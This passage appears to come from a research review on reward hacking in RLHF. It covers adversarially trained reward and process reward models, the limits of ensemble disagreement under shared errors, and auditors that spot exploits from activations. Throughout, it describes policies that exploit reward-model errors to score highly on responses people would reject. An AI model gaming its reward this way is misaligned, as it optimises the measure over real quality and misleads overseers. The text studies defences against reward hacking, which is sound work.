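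Model judges seem to be more reliable on some responses than on others. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two of the paper's authors labelled 200 comparisons of policy responses. They agreed with GPT-5-nano about 75% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). But Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the Adv-RM attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. Part of this gap arises because a model's preference counted only if it held in both orders of presentation. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% under the same rule, however, so Llama probably missed faults that people noticed. Model judges may therefore be least reliable on the responses that robust training is meant to catch.

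### Models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores every step of a worked solution (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one against a generator that rewrites correct steps to introduce errors. The generator receives a reward of +1 if its step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. An algorithm checks whether the step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. The errors became subtler as training went on. On a dice problem, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later used a plain average where the problem required a weighted one.

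This is one of the few studies that compare a robust reward model with human labels. On part of PRM800K, a set of solutions whose steps people had marked as right or wrong, the adversarially trained model agreed with the labels more closely than models trained with other methods did. The study did not compare it with the same model trained without the adversary.

The team also used the reward model to guide four language models through maths problems, which needs no judge because the answers are known. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival reward model, but a simple average of their individual scores gives 2.3. On the benchmark most like the training data, the robust model scored the same or up to 1.8 points lower. It also repeatedly accepted the use of theorems whose conditions did not hold, such as a test for alternating series applied to a series that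 doesn't alternate. The generator may rarely have produced such errors, which would have given the reward model little chance to learn to reject them.

### When reward models disagree

Adv-RM assumes that a response is probably bad if two reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in their simulation and found that disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among responses from the attacking policy, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses.

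The second figure depends heavily on how the attack works. The target's scores were similar for both groups, so a large disagreement between the models on the attacks mostly means that the second model gave a very low score. Weighting the two models equally reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 16% under a strict definition of success. A very low score from one model seems to be a much stronger signal than disagreement alone.

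Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain what disagreement leaves out. Suppose that each of $J$ reward models makes an error $e_j=c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is independent for each. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average error})=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

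The common error doesn't appear in the second formula. Two models that both overrate a response by 2 points give it the same wrong score. If one of them instead underrates it by 2, their scores differ by 4 points but average to the correct value. Afrin and Shihab prove that the common error can't be detected from the scores alone, so some outside measure of quality is necessary.

Policies exploit errors that reward models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models were harder to exploit than single ones, but still failed when all members made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the average verdict of four evaluators, and that average kept improving after the model's accuracy on maths problems had begun to fall.

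*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models in the same way and found that they disagreed even on ordinary benchmark pairs. Uncertainty estimates are still somewhat useful. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), reward models were generally more accurate on the responses they were most certain about, though the benefit varied between datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the reward model's size and initialization mattered most.

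Adv-RM can therefore remove weaknesses specific to one reward model, but it will miss any that both models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. When attacks stopped succeeding after two rounds, this particular search had run out of examples, but people might still reject other responses that both models score highly.

### Inside the reward model

Nobody seems to have tested whether adversarial training brings a reward model's internal representations closer to human judgment. The closest work is *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a policy searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model, and a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's activations. An auditor trained on one type of task also helped suppress exploits in others.

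A reward model's activations can therefore distinguish an exploit from an honest response even when its score doesn't. The auditor might be detecting poor quality, which people would also notice, or unusual text. Testing it on good responses written in an odd style would help tell these two possibilities apart. Training one auditor on an ordinary reward model and another on its Adv-RM version would then show whether robust training changes what the activations contain or only how the model turns them into a score.
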